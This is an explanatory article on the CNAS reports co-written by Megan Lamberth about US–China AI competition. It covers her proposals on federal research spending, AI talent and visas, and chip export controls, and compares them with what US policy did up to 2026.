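# Megan Lamberth on US–China AI competition and national AI strategy

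## Megan Lamberth's career and the case for a national technology strategy

Megan Lamberth is a technology policy researcher who worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. There she co-wrote several reports on how the United States should compete with China in artificial intelligence (AI) and other technologies. Both governments had by then come to see AI as a source of economic and military power. China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In February 2019 President Trump had signed an executive order directing federal agencies to prioritize AI, but it set no budget targets. Lamberth and her co-authors argued for a national technology strategy, a single government-wide framework for choosing, funding and protecting technologies and regularly revisiting those choices.

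Lamberth studied criminal justice at Sam Houston State University and earned a master's degree in international affairs at Texas A&M University's Bush School of Government and Public Service, according to her CNAS profile. She then held a fellowship at the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign-policy forum within the Aspen Institute, where she helped plan its summer workshop. At CNAS she worked in the Technology and National Security Program, where she was a research assistant in August 2020, a research associate by January 2021 and later an associate fellow. She was still an associate fellow on 28 September 2022, when Roaten (2022) quoted her in *Chips Act Gives Hope to U.S. Semiconductor Industry* on the chips needed to replace weapons sent to Ukraine. CNAS now lists her as a former fellow.

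Lamberth wrote very little of the work alone. One clear exception is a February 2019 opinion article for C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, on what should follow the AI strategies that the White House and the Pentagon had just published. Her individual views otherwise appear mostly in remarks to journalists. For example, she told FedScoop (2022) that she liked the Pentagon's recognition that future uses of AI may need different kinds of oversight. CNAS's website also credits the Roaten article to her, but it only quotes her. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer who became the programme's director, co-wrote all her strategy reports.

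CNAS takes no institutional positions and publishes the names of its donors. Its three strategy reports of 2021, two of them co-written by Lamberth, were part of a project that CNAS's *U.S. National Technology Strategy* page describes as government-supported. Part of the money came from the US Air Force Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis, so a military office helped pay for research that concluded the government should spend more on technology and take a more active role in it. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but the funding is relevant because much of the case rests on the authors' judgement.

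### The American AI Century

The first of the large reports, CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019), has six authors: Rasser, Lamberth, Ainikki Riikonen, Chelsea Guo, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. In the foreword, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, advises readers to look elsewhere for a primer on AI or a long argument about its importance. The report is mostly a list of recommendations for Congress and the White House, in seven groups.

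The research proposals include the spending target, tax credits and joint projects with other countries. The talent proposals include more money for technical education and university research, and visa reforms. Another group addresses illicit technology transfer through espionage and theft. The hardware proposals range from subsidised computing for universities to controls on chipmaking machines. The remaining groups cover norms for the use of AI, the government's readiness to adopt it, and standards and measurement.

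Several terms in this report recur in all the later ones. Compute is the processing power, supplied by chips, that developers need to train and run AI systems. It was already expensive in 2019. The report put the cloud computing for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at about $35 million, far more than a university department could afford. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. AI is a difficult case because so much of the research is open and unclassified, and a spy can plausibly claim a civilian purpose. An export control is a legal limit on selling or sending specified goods, software or know-how abroad. The report questioned whether such controls suit AI software and favored applying them to chipmaking equipment.

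They reject the view that America can rely on its companies, a laissez-faire approach they see in the Trump administration's limited guidance and funding. They argue that federal money was essential to the transistor, the Global Positioning System and the Internet, so the lead that the market now seems to maintain on its own began with public investment decades ago. Federal research spending fell from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 1976 to about 0.7 percent in 2018, and the American share of the world's research spending fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2016.

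The second decline is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1960 much of Asia was poor and Europe was still catching up, and no American budget could have kept the share at 69 percent once those economies grew. The fall in federal spending matters more, because the government is the largest funder of basic research, which companies have little incentive to pay for.

### The $25 billion target

The authors asked Congress to raise federal spending on AI research from about $5 billion a year to $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025. The $5 billion combined about $4 billion in unclassified defence spending for fiscal 2020, according to a Bloomberg analysis, with the nearly $1 billion the White House had requested for civilian agencies. A fivefold rise in five years means growth of about 38 percent a year.

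They called this affordable because $25 billion is less than 19 percent of the president's fiscal 2020 request for all unclassified research, which implies a total of roughly $132 billion. But AI's share of that total would have risen from about 4 percent to 19 percent. To cover the increase, either the whole research budget had to grow by about 15 percent or other fields had to give up $20 billion. The authors wanted new money, and warned that agencies told to fit AI into their current budgets would displace other research or relabel existing projects as AI.

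That worry applies to the target itself. The report also urges the government to settle on a definition of AI, partly so that it can track what agencies spend. Neither the $5 billion nor the $25 billion was therefore based on an agreed definition, and agencies could have met part of the goal by relabelling existing spending as AI.

The authors justify the figure by precedent rather than by an estimate of what the research would need. The Manhattan Project cost $23 billion over five years in 2018 dollars, NASA averaged $37.7 billion a year between 1960 and 1973, and the Pentagon had recently requested an $18.1 billion increase in research money in a single year. These cases show that Washington can find such sums, but not that AI laboratories outside industry could have spent them well. The authors partly concede this limit by recommending a phased increase. They also acknowledge that nobody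 outside the Chinese government had complete figures for Chinese spending, so they couldn't use it as a benchmark. In the private sector the United States was far ahead. Alphabet, IBM, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon together spent $80.5 billion on research of all kinds in 2018, against $9.1 billion for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

The government almost certainly missed the target. In May 2024, a few months before fiscal 2025 began, four senators led by Chuck Schumer were still urging Congress to work up to $32 billion a year for non-defence AI, a figure they took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025, less than half of the $4 billion that Lamberth and her co-authors had used as their starting point. The gap probably reflects different definitions more than cuts.

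### Taking the Helm

Thirteen months later, in CNAS's *Taking the Helm* (2021), Rasser and Lamberth widened the argument from AI to technology in general. They describe American policy as reactive and piecemeal, with separate strategies for AI, quantum science and 5G mobile networks but nothing that tied them together. They treat 5G as a cautionary example because Beijing began preparing years before Washington and backed Huawei, which had won a large share of the world market by the time American officials reacted.

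They organise their proposed strategy under four pillars: promote, protect, partner and plan. "Promote" covers research funding, education, immigration and shared computing facilities. "Protect" covers export controls, investment screening, counter-espionage and supply chains. "Partner" covers joint research, common norms and standards, and a technology alliance of like-minded countries. "Plan" covers a commitment to review the strategy regularly, because some of its bets will go wrong, and permanent staff to forecast technology.

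The research targets are much larger than the one for AI. Rasser and Lamberth wanted federal research spending to rise from about 0.7 percent of GDP in 2020 to at least 2 percent by 2030, and total public and private spending to rise from just under 3 percent to at least 4.5 percent. The federal government would supply most of the increase, since spending from all other sources would rise only from a little under 2.3 percent of GDP to 2.5 percent. Federal spending of 2 percent would slightly exceed the peak of about 1.9 percent in 1964, at the height of the Apollo programme. In the 2020 US economy of about $21 trillion, the extra 1.3 percentage points would come to more than $270 billion a year. Rasser and Lamberth don't say which taxes would rise or which programmes would be cut to pay for it.

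Spending on that scale still needs direction, and they accept that the United States can't lead in everything. They propose sorting technologies into four classes.

| Class | What the United States should aim for | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge | The most advanced capabilities in the world | AI and microelectronics; quantum computing |
| World-class | A place among the best, with some niche strengths | Telecommunications; biotechnology |
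| Fast follower | Strong capabilities, while others take the first risks | None |
| Over-the-horizon | Basic research across all fields, as insurance against surprise | None |

They put AI in the leading-edge class as a "keystone technology," one on which other economic and military advantages depend. Quantum computing is in the same class because a breakthrough there could upset the existing order. Their recommendations show roughly what the label would mean in practice. The government would pay for more research and set up a National Research Cloud, a pool of public compute and data for academics. It would join allies in keeping chipmaking equipment from China and in setting norms for the use of AI, and it would keep a separate AI strategy under regular review.

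Rasser and Lamberth say they offer a way to draw up a list of priority technologies, not a definitive list. That is reasonable for a think tank, but it leaves out the hard part, which is telling an industry that it will not be a priority. A priority scheme is useful when it helps a government do this, but the fast-follower row, where it would have to happen, is empty. They also give no test for deciding which class a technology belongs to, so every agency and trade association could argue for the top one.

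### The machinery of government

The next two CNAS reports in the series cover questions such as who would do the sorting. Loren DeJonge Schulman and Ainikki Riikonen wrote the first, *Trust the Process* (2021), without Lamberth. Borrowing a phrase from two colleagues, they warn that a strategy without dedicated processes may be no more than a "really long speech". Their main proposal is a deputy national security adviser for technology competition, who would answer to the White House's security, economic and science offices.

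Lamberth also co-wrote CNAS's *From Plan to Action* (2021) with Rasser and John Costello. Most of their proposals concern the Department of Commerce, which both promotes trade and controls exports. They thought it was badly equipped to control exports, and wanted to expand the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs those controls, to also protect technology supply chains. Their model was the Treasury, which had combined its intelligence, rule-making and enforcement against terrorist finance in one office.

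Commerce would also join the US intelligence community, with a firewall to keep the census and the standards institute separate from intelligence work. It would routinely survey industries, using its existing powers to compel answers. It would also get its own office to issue loans and purchase commitments under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government support domestic production of goods it needs for national security. At the time, only the Pentagon could issue them. Costello had been the department's deputy assistant secretary for intelligence and security, so he knew the gaps first-hand, but he was also, in effect, recommending the expansion of his old office.

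The other main proposal is a Technology Security Coordination Group, a standing committee for the officials who run reviews of foreign investment, foreign equipment and telecommunications licences. The case of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, illustrates the problem the group is meant to address. In 2020 one set of officials was reviewing ByteDance's acquisition of another app while others sought to ban TikTok through a separate process. Officials in such reviews have to answer many of the same questions about a company, but the law barred the investment reviewers from sharing the confidential business information they had gathered.

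Federal agencies disagreed about which technologies were critical. The lists in the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the plans of the State and Commerce departments overlapped only a little, though all were published within weeks of one another. In 2020 the White House issued a list of 20 broad categories without giving reasons for including them. Costello, Rasser and Lamberth concluded that coherent execution would be "near impossible" without new coordinating bodies.

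This is the best-supported part of the programme because it rests on specific failures that a reader can check. The analogy with the Treasury is shakier. Officials who track terrorist money are looking for a few illicit payments, while most trade in technology is lawful and profitable, so an over-zealous supply-chain office could do much more damage. The early reception is weak evidence either way. At a CNAS webinar in March 2021, covered in Nextgov's *Experts Explore the Need for a National Technology Strategy*, Michèle Flournoy insisted that the White House had to lead implementation, and Schulman called for a baseline vision at the outset. But Flournoy chaired CNAS's board, and Schulman was about to publish her own report in the series.

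### Picking winners

A common objection to a national technology strategy is that governments choose badly. Industrial policy, meaning government action to develop, grow or redirect parts of the economy towards a set goal, had been close to a term of abuse in Washington since the 1980s. Rasser and Lamberth treat the economist Charles Schultze, who chaired President Carter's Council of Economic Advisers, as the leading critic of industrial policy. They agree with his criticism, as they describe it, of attempts to protect jobs in declining industries and steer the business of individual firms. They say their strategy would instead rely on public research, education and infrastructure, with tax and immigration rules that support them.

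This answers only part of the objection. They acknowledge that critics also say the government lacks the capacity to set the right priorities. That criticism applies directly to a scheme for ranking technologies by national importance, whether or not any firm gets a subsidy.

Rasser and Lamberth use history as evidence that Washington can carry out a national technology strategy, and SEMATECH is the closest case. American firms made about 60 percent of the world's semiconductors through most of the 1960s and 1970s but less than 40 percent by the late 1980s, as Japanese rivals gained. In 1987 the government joined 14 American companies in a research consortium, SEMATECH. Over eight years the Pentagon's research agency put in about $870 million, which the companies matched. By the mid-1990s the American industry led again. Rasser and Lamberth admit that SEMATECH's exact effect is hard to measure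 but say it "certainly contributed". The timing fits their claim, but it also fits other explanations: a 1986 trade agreement with Japan, Japan's slump after 1990, and the rise of the microprocessor, in which American firms were strong. SEMATECH also used existing methods to help an established industry catch up with a visible rival, which is easier than choosing among technologies that nobody has yet made to work.

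The space race is a flawed precedent for a different reason. The Moon landing shows that a government can reach a clear technical goal when it is the only customer and will pay almost anything, but competition with China in AI has no such finish line, and private companies now do most of the spending. The broader record of those years is better evidence. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress created NASA, paid for scientific education and raised research spending until the government funded nearly 70 percent of all American research. That money, spread across universities and firms, led to the Internet and much else. Rasser and Lamberth draw this lesson themselves, citing the historian Margaret O'Mara on how "indirectly, competitively" the government spent. The lesson supports large research budgets, but it gives little help to federal officials trying to rank technologies.

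The cases they discuss at length are also all successes. A fair test would include failures such as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress set up in 1980 to replace imported oil and closed within six years.

### What Washington did next

In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, by 64 votes to 33 in the Senate and 243 to 187 in the House. The CGO, a research centre at Utah State University, puts the total at $280 billion over a decade, including $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry and about $200 billion for research, its commercialisation, workforce training and other economic programmes. Even if every dollar had gone to research, that would have been $28 billion a year, only about a tenth of the increase that Rasser and Lamberth wanted. Congress also has to approve most of the science money each year.

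In July 2025 the Trump administration published its own framework, *America's AI Action Plan*, with sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of it resembles the CNAS programme, including tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, pressure on allies to match them, and computing resources for academic researchers. Unlike that programme, it contains no target for federal research spending and no proposal to admit more foreign scientists. It also opens with the removal of regulations. On these points it is close to the laissez-faire approach that Lamberth and her co-authors had criticised in the first Trump administration.

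But a month later, the same administration converted grants for the chipmaker Intel, most of them under the CHIPS Act, into a government stake of about 10 percent. Rasser and Lamberth had listed promoting national champions among the Chinese practices that were "anathema to the American system". They had expected to argue with people who wanted the government to do less, and had not planned for a government that would both cut rules and buy shares.

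In defence, federal policy in 2026 has emphasised speed. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a new AI strategy at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and its plans to put commercial language models on classified networks. In CNAS's *Institutional Roadblocks to the Defense Department's Adoption of AI* (2020), Lamberth and Rasser had studied what slows such plans. They blamed resistance to disruptive change, poor understanding of what AI can do, and a habit of equating AI with futuristic robot weapons while overlooking the systems already in use. They recommended an execution plan with metrics, AI training for all personnel, and promotion criteria that reward adoption. In March, Scharre (2026), their co-author on the 2019 report, still named rigid bureaucracies, slow acquisition and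 a military culture averse to change as the real obstacles.

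## AI talent, immigration and research security

Larger research budgets require more researchers, and Lamberth thought the United States had too few. In December 2019, the military news site Breaking Defense published her solo article *America Desperately Needs AI Talent, Immigrants Included*, which condenses the immigration proposals in *The American AI Century*, released earlier that month.

In that CNAS report, Lamberth and her co-authors wrote that the United States would need a generation to produce a new cohort of American-born scientists and engineers, but employers could recruit skilled immigrants at once. Foreign nationals already made up more than half of the country's top AI talent.

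Reforms that begin in primary school take about a generation to produce researchers, but reforms that begin at university take less time. An American who graduated in 2019 and found a funded doctoral place could have been a trained researcher by about 2025. For schools, the report proposed federal grants for AI lessons and teacher training, and the $4 billion that an earlier initiative, Computer Science for All, had sought but never received. It also proposed more research money for universities, where federal grants had fallen from $45.5 billion in 2011 to $40.9 billion in 2017 and companies were hiring away the people who would teach the next cohort. Immigration is still faster than either kind of reform, and it draws on graduates from around the world.

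### The existing visas

American technology companies rely most on the H-1B, a temporary work visa that Congress created in 1990. An employer petitions for a foreign worker to fill a job that requires specialised knowledge and normally at least a bachelor's degree. The law caps new visas at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, but universities and nonprofit research organisations can hire outside the cap. Employers filed 236,000 applications in 2017 and 199,000 in 2018, and a lottery decided which went forward.

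According to the CNAS report, officials also denied 32 percent of new applicants in fiscal 2019, up from 6 percent in fiscal 2015. The later figure may be provisional, since that fiscal year had ended less than three months before publication. The report suggests that denials rose because a 2017 order by President Trump led officials to take a stricter view of which jobs qualify. A higher cap would have helped applicants who lost the lottery but would not have addressed the denials.

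They asked Congress to raise the visa cap, without naming a new number, and to exempt people with advanced degrees. The exemption would cover every eligible field, not just AI, and would give universities a reason to market short master's courses as a route to a visa. They also wanted to reserve some visas for start-ups and small firms, which struggle with paperwork that Google or Amazon can easily handle.

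Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign students work in their field for up to a year, or up to three years for graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The number of permits is not capped, and the government issued 172,000 to STEM students in 2016, up from 73,000 in 2014. Some lawmakers wanted to limit or abolish the programme, which the authors thought would be a mistake. OPT is valuable to AI companies partly because graduates can start work immediately and enter the H-1B lottery more than once.

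To sponsor a worker for permanent residence (a green card), an employer must usually first show that it can't find a suitable American. Employers can skip this step for occupations on Schedule A, the Labor Department's list of jobs for which it already accepts that suitable Americans are hard to find. The authors wanted AI specialists added to the list. This is probably the easiest of their proposals to carry out, because the department could do it without Congress. But it would not increase the number of green cards, and per-country limits already make many Indian and Chinese applicants wait years for one.

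### One student's path through the F-prime visa

Their most original proposal is a new student visa, the "F-prime". If a Chinese graduate won a place on an approved master's course in machine learning starting in 2021, the FBI and the State Department would screen her, and she would commit to working in an AI-relevant field in the United States for at least ten years after graduating. Her visa would allow "dual intent", meaning she could openly plan to stay. An ordinary student visa requires the holder to keep a home abroad and come only temporarily.

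She graduates in 2023 and receives a ten-year conditional green card. She doesn't need an employer to sponsor her, so she can join a large company, leave it for a start-up or found her own. In 2032, after nine years of work, she can apply for permanent residence or citizenship, which she receives after completing the tenth year.

The freedom to change jobs is the best feature of the plan. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, which gives the employer leverage that it doesn't have over Americans. An F-prime worker could simply leave, so she would be harder to underpay.

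Defining AI work would be difficult because the government had no agreed definition of AI. Officials would have to judge thousands of careers against whatever definition they chose. A biologist who trains models would presumably qualify, but a bank analyst who uses them might not.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. The government can't make anyone work in AI, so its only real sanction is to withdraw residence, which would mean expelling the kind of specialist the programme is meant to keep. The proposal includes no rules for redundancy, illness or a change of field, and it leaves open whether the new green cards would count against existing annual limits.

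They expected the long commitment to attract the best students, those already inclined to stay. It might deter them instead. Most green-card holders can apply for citizenship after five years, so a student confident of getting an ordinary green card has little reason to accept ten years of conditions.

### Screening for espionage

The check on the F-prime applicant was part of a wider plan. The authors wanted consular officers to be able to refuse visas on signs of espionage risk, such as Chinese government funding or a very specific interest in defence technology. They supported two bills, one that would have barred students and researchers employed, funded or sponsored by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and another that would have required background checks for students on sensitive projects. They considered the bills sensible but too narrow for a dual-use technology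 such as AI.

They also wanted to avoid profiling Chinese students by focusing on espionage methods and the technologies that spies want. That is hard to reconcile with broad screening. Chinese state funding, one of the warning signs, can mean an ordinary scholarship as well as military sponsorship, and it applies almost entirely to Chinese applicants. A student interested in image recognition could go on to work on medical scanning or missile guidance. The report's only count of military researchers is also small. It cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimate that China had sent 500 military scientists to the United States since 2007, or about 40 a year. That number supports the narrow rule on PLA ties better than it supports the report's broader screening.

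In the 2021 CNAS report *Taking the Helm*, Rasser and Lamberth also supported a blunter test, praising the first Trump administration for denying visas to Chinese nationals with direct ties to PLA-affiliated universities. Officers can apply such a rule without judging a research plan, but it also excludes people who have no military role.

The CNAS authors proposed gentler measures for universities. They wanted to bring back the National Security Higher Education Advisory Board, through which the FBI had discussed espionage and other threats with university leaders from 2005 until it disbanded the board in February 2018. Two months after that, the American Council on Education, writing for 15 education groups, asked for a similar forum. The CNAS authors also wanted State Department training to help academics recognise suspicious requests. They quote a PLA researcher's remark that foreigners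 "can be asked to develop an algorithm" without learning how China will use it. Visa screening can't prevent that, because the foreigner may be an American academic working in the United States. Teaching academics to ask about the end use might, and it would cost little.

### How large was the shortage?

The authors base their case for more visas on a shortage they admit they can't measure. Instead, they cite more than 300,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs in the United States, a number on course to reach 1.8 million by 2022, and a forecast of 3.5 million STEM jobs by 2025, with more than 2 million of them unfilled. These broader figures are weak evidence of how many machine-learning researchers the country lacked.

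Both forecasts also seem to have been misread. The 1.8 million figure matches a worldwide projection from 2017, and the STEM figures match a forecast by Deloitte, a consulting firm, for manufacturing jobs of all kinds.

The better evidence is specific to AI. Job postings were rising while the number of job seekers had levelled off, and companies were luring professors away with higher salaries and better computing resources. A company that pays enough will still fill its posts, so an economist might call this a tight market rather than a shortage. But universities, start-ups and government agencies can't pay those salaries, so they lose people even when the big companies are fully staffed.

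### American workers

Opponents of more visas argue that employers use them to avoid paying Americans properly. The Center for Immigration Studies' *How The Trump Administration Can Strengthen Its New H-1B Reforms* argues that lotteries can't distinguish a low-paid worker with a valuable skill from one who merely saves the employer money. The think tank favours less immigration, but the pay rules partly support its complaint. Employers could pay an entry-level H-1B worker as little as about the 17th percentile of local wages for comparable work, according to Prokerala's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), an account of a Congressional Research Service report. In March 2026 the Labor Department proposed raising that floor to the 34th percentile.

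The usual reply is that jobs don't simply pass to Americans when visas disappear. Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026) warns that employers may delay projects, leave posts empty or move work abroad. The Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) forecasts that a proposed fee on OPT would lead to about 46,000 fewer Americans enrolling in bachelor's and master's programmes each year, because universities would lose foreign tuition that helps pay for American students. Both organisations favour skilled immigration.

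The reply is fairly convincing when applied to AI researchers, since companies compete for them with high pay and rarely hire them as cheap labour. It is weaker for the H-1B programme as a whole. Lamberth and her co-authors wanted a higher cap for every occupation, which would have let in more of the low-paid workers critics object to. Choosing applicants by salary would have addressed much of this objection.

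### Fees and rules since 2025

In February 2026 the second Trump administration replaced the random H-1B visa lottery with a weighted one, in which a job in the highest of four wage bands gets four entries and a job in the lowest gets one. This should help AI companies that pay well, but it hurts the start-ups for which Lamberth wanted to reserve visas.

The administration has also tried to charge far more for foreign workers:

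| Measure | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B fee (September 2025) | Employers hiring from abroad | Blocked in court; collection suspended |
| $103,265 H-1B fee (August 2026) | Employers hiring under the cap, from abroad or within the country | Proposed |
| OPT fees of $70,000, then $30,000 (October 2026) | Universities and other schools | Proposed |

*Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, describes the court cases over the first fee. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but a court in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. In September Trump extended his order for another year, and within two weeks a judge in a separate case blocked it. The Department of Homeland Security then suspended the fee while the cases continue.

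The fee had already changed hiring. Forum Together reports that petitions for workers abroad fell 91 percent between September 2025 and May 2026. According to Prokerala, the Congressional Research Service says the fall was limited to employers exempt from the visa cap, such as universities. Employers under the cap still used all 85,000 visas, probably because the fee didn't apply to people already in the country. If the Congressional Research Service is right, the order did much of its damage to research institutions, although it was aimed at companies that replace Americans.

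The August proposal would close that gap by charging for workers already in the United States. The Institute for Progress, in a commentary listed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026), suggests that the proposal could leave the cap unfilled. If so, raising the cap, which was Lamberth's first request to Congress, would have no effect.

In *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), DHS proposes charges that would total $100,000 for a STEM graduate who uses all three years of OPT. It aims to combat fraud and protect American workers. DHS argues that only about 20 percent of foreign students used OPT in 2024, but the Institute for Progress points out that this includes students who are years from graduating. The share is 54 percent among graduates and 67 percent among those with doctorates. The institute's own forecast of the fall in OPT use ranges from 23 to 99 percent, which is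 too wide to plan around. A leading AI company could easily reimburse a university for the fee, but a start-up or small laboratory probably couldn't.

Studying in the US has become less secure for foreign students. In July 2026, DHS finalised a rule that admits them for fixed terms instead of the length of their course, according to Law360's *DHS Finalizes Fixed Admission Terms For Foreign Students*. In August, DHS tightened the rules on internships during a degree, and Harvard and MIT paused some approvals.

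### Where AI researchers work

China now employs more of the world's top AI researchers than the United States does. Its share rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to a Carnegie China study described in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma, who wrote the study with Yang Binyi, attributes the change to push factors and to the pull of a "formidable" Chinese industry, with companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

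This doesn't mean that Chinese researchers are leaving America in large numbers. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe an enduring American strength built on Chinese talent. China has also had trouble attracting people from elsewhere, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite move.

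The American problem is that fewer AI scholars are moving to the United States. According to a Stanford report cited by Fortune (2026), the number has fallen 89 percent since 2017. Much of that decline came before the 2025 fees, so the fees can't be its only cause.

China has less need to bring researchers back from abroad. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* that researchers at Stanford and its Hoover Institution found that China now produces leading AI researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad. In 2021, Rasser and Lamberth had called the contest for talent "a true zero-sum element" of the competition. That holds for researchers choosing between the two countries, but not for those whom China trains and who never consider leaving. Easier visas could still attract researchers who are choosing, but to match the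 growth in those who never consider leaving, the United States would have to train more researchers itself. This makes the university grants in the 2019 report more important than its emphasis on immigration implied.

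## Chip export controls and cooperation with allies

Researchers and algorithms cross borders easily, but chipmaking machines are large and expensive, and few companies can build them. Lamberth and her co-authors therefore saw hardware as the part of AI that the United States and its allies could best control. They proposed agreeing with allies on broad limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, while only rarely limiting sales of the chips themselves. From 2022 Washington restricted both, and by 2026 it was relaxing the limits on chips.

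### Machines rather than chips

American firms held about half of the world market in chip design when the 2019 CNAS report appeared, but most fabrication took place overseas. China relied heavily on imported chips and wanted to produce more of its own under its Made in China 2025 plan, but Chinese companies couldn't do so without foreign machines. The report calls such an effort to replace imported technology with domestic production "indigenisation".

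The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 90 percent of the chipmaking equipment market. The Dutch company ASML was the sole supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits. If those three governments refused export licences, a Chinese chipmaker would have almost no other suppliers. The market is still about as concentrated. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts the 2024 shares of value added at 41 percent for the United States and 24 percent each for Europe and Japan. On those figures, most of the industry is outside the United States, which is why Lamberth and her coauthors wanted allies to join.

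In the 2021 CNAS report *Taking the Helm*, Rasser and Lamberth argued for continuing to sell chips to China. They said that most chips are commodity items and that selling them to China need not harm American security. The sales bring in revenue that American companies can spend on research. Chinese buyers who can get good foreign chips also have less reason to support domestic suppliers, so fewer subsidised Chinese rivals would emerge. The 2019 report allowed exceptions for Huawei and a few companies linked to the Chinese military.

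The revenue argument also counts against their own equipment controls. Chinese spending on new plants had produced much of the equipment industry's recent growth, so a ban would take research money from the firms whose lead it was supposed to protect. The 2019 paper acknowledged this and called for more federal research on chip design, fabrication and packaging.

A more serious problem is that the best AI chips are not commodities. According to the 2019 report, compute can make or break an AI project, and the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, or growing about elevenfold a year. At that rate, a shipment of top-end AI chips could matter far more than millions of ordinary ones. Rasser and Lamberth's claim about most chips did not cover this small, important group.

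### From the October 2022 rules to the H200

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Wilse-Samson writes in *Chapter 4* of an online textbook that the rules also restricted Americans from supporting Chinese chip development and covered foreign-made products that use American technology. Nvidia could no longer sell China its A100 and H100, the leading chips for training AI models.

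CNAS (2025) traces the American controls back to 2019. The main steps were:

| Date | Measure | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EUV machines blocked from China | Equipment |
| October 2022 | Broad US rules | Equipment and chips |
| July and September 2023 | Japanese and Dutch licensing rules | Equipment |
| 2023 to 2025 | Repeated tightening of US rules | Chips |
| January 2025 | US caps on compute exports to most countries, later rescinded | Chips |
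| From December 2025 | US permission for some H200 sales to China | Chips |

The equipment controls closely resemble what Lamberth and her co-authors proposed, except that Washington acted first and negotiated with its partners afterwards. Chinese chipmakers had most of a year to stock up before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect. *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, a paper from the Brussels free-trade think tank ECIPE, warns that unilateral controls can also push foreign companies to replace American components. CNAS (2023) points out that even US export control law treats coordinated controls as generally more effective in the long term. But reaching agreement first might have taken even longer, and Washington's claim to authority over foreign goods made with American technology gave the allies a reason to negotiate.

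The October 2022 chip controls went against Scharre and Lamberth's advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which CNAS published five days after the rules, they warned that controls can speed up a target country's efforts to produce the technology itself.

The second Trump administration has since moved partway back towards selling chips to China. In December 2025 the president said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an improved version of the H100. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributes the softer policy to alarm at Beijing's export controls on rare earths, minerals that many industries need. If he is right, Washington adopted something close to Rasser and Lamberth's position on chips for reasons largely unrelated to their argument.

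### Chinese chips in 2026

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) as Huawei in 2026. That ratio should fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times as much total compute as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

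Huawei also has to use older manufacturing processes, in the 5–7 nanometre class, probably in large part because it lacks EUV machines. That makes its reliance on these processes the best evidence for the equipment controls that Lamberth and her co-authors proposed. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built this way isn't due until 2030.

A data centre in Inner Mongolia shows what Huawei can build under these limits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the site has as much compute as 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects the site to have about 74 percent more compute by early 2028 but to use about twice as much power. These estimates draw on satellite images, models of cooling equipment and company disclosures.

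Chinese chips have nonetheless started to handle inference, or running a finished model, for some popular models, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. They are also beginning to power training runs, which are generally harder to move to new hardware. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI calls the chips' software bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

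That preference supports part of Rasser and Lamberth's argument. If Nvidia's best chips were freely on sale, many Chinese AI companies would buy them instead of Huawei's, so the 2022 rules protected Huawei from its strongest competitor.

However, Beijing can also protect Huawei by approving chip imports selectively or making buyers take domestic chips too, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains. China could then import enough H200s to ease its shortage while still guaranteeing Huawei a market. American controls did not create the policy of self-reliance either. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that self-reliance was party doctrine long before the controls, and the CNAS example, Made in China 2025, dates from 2015.

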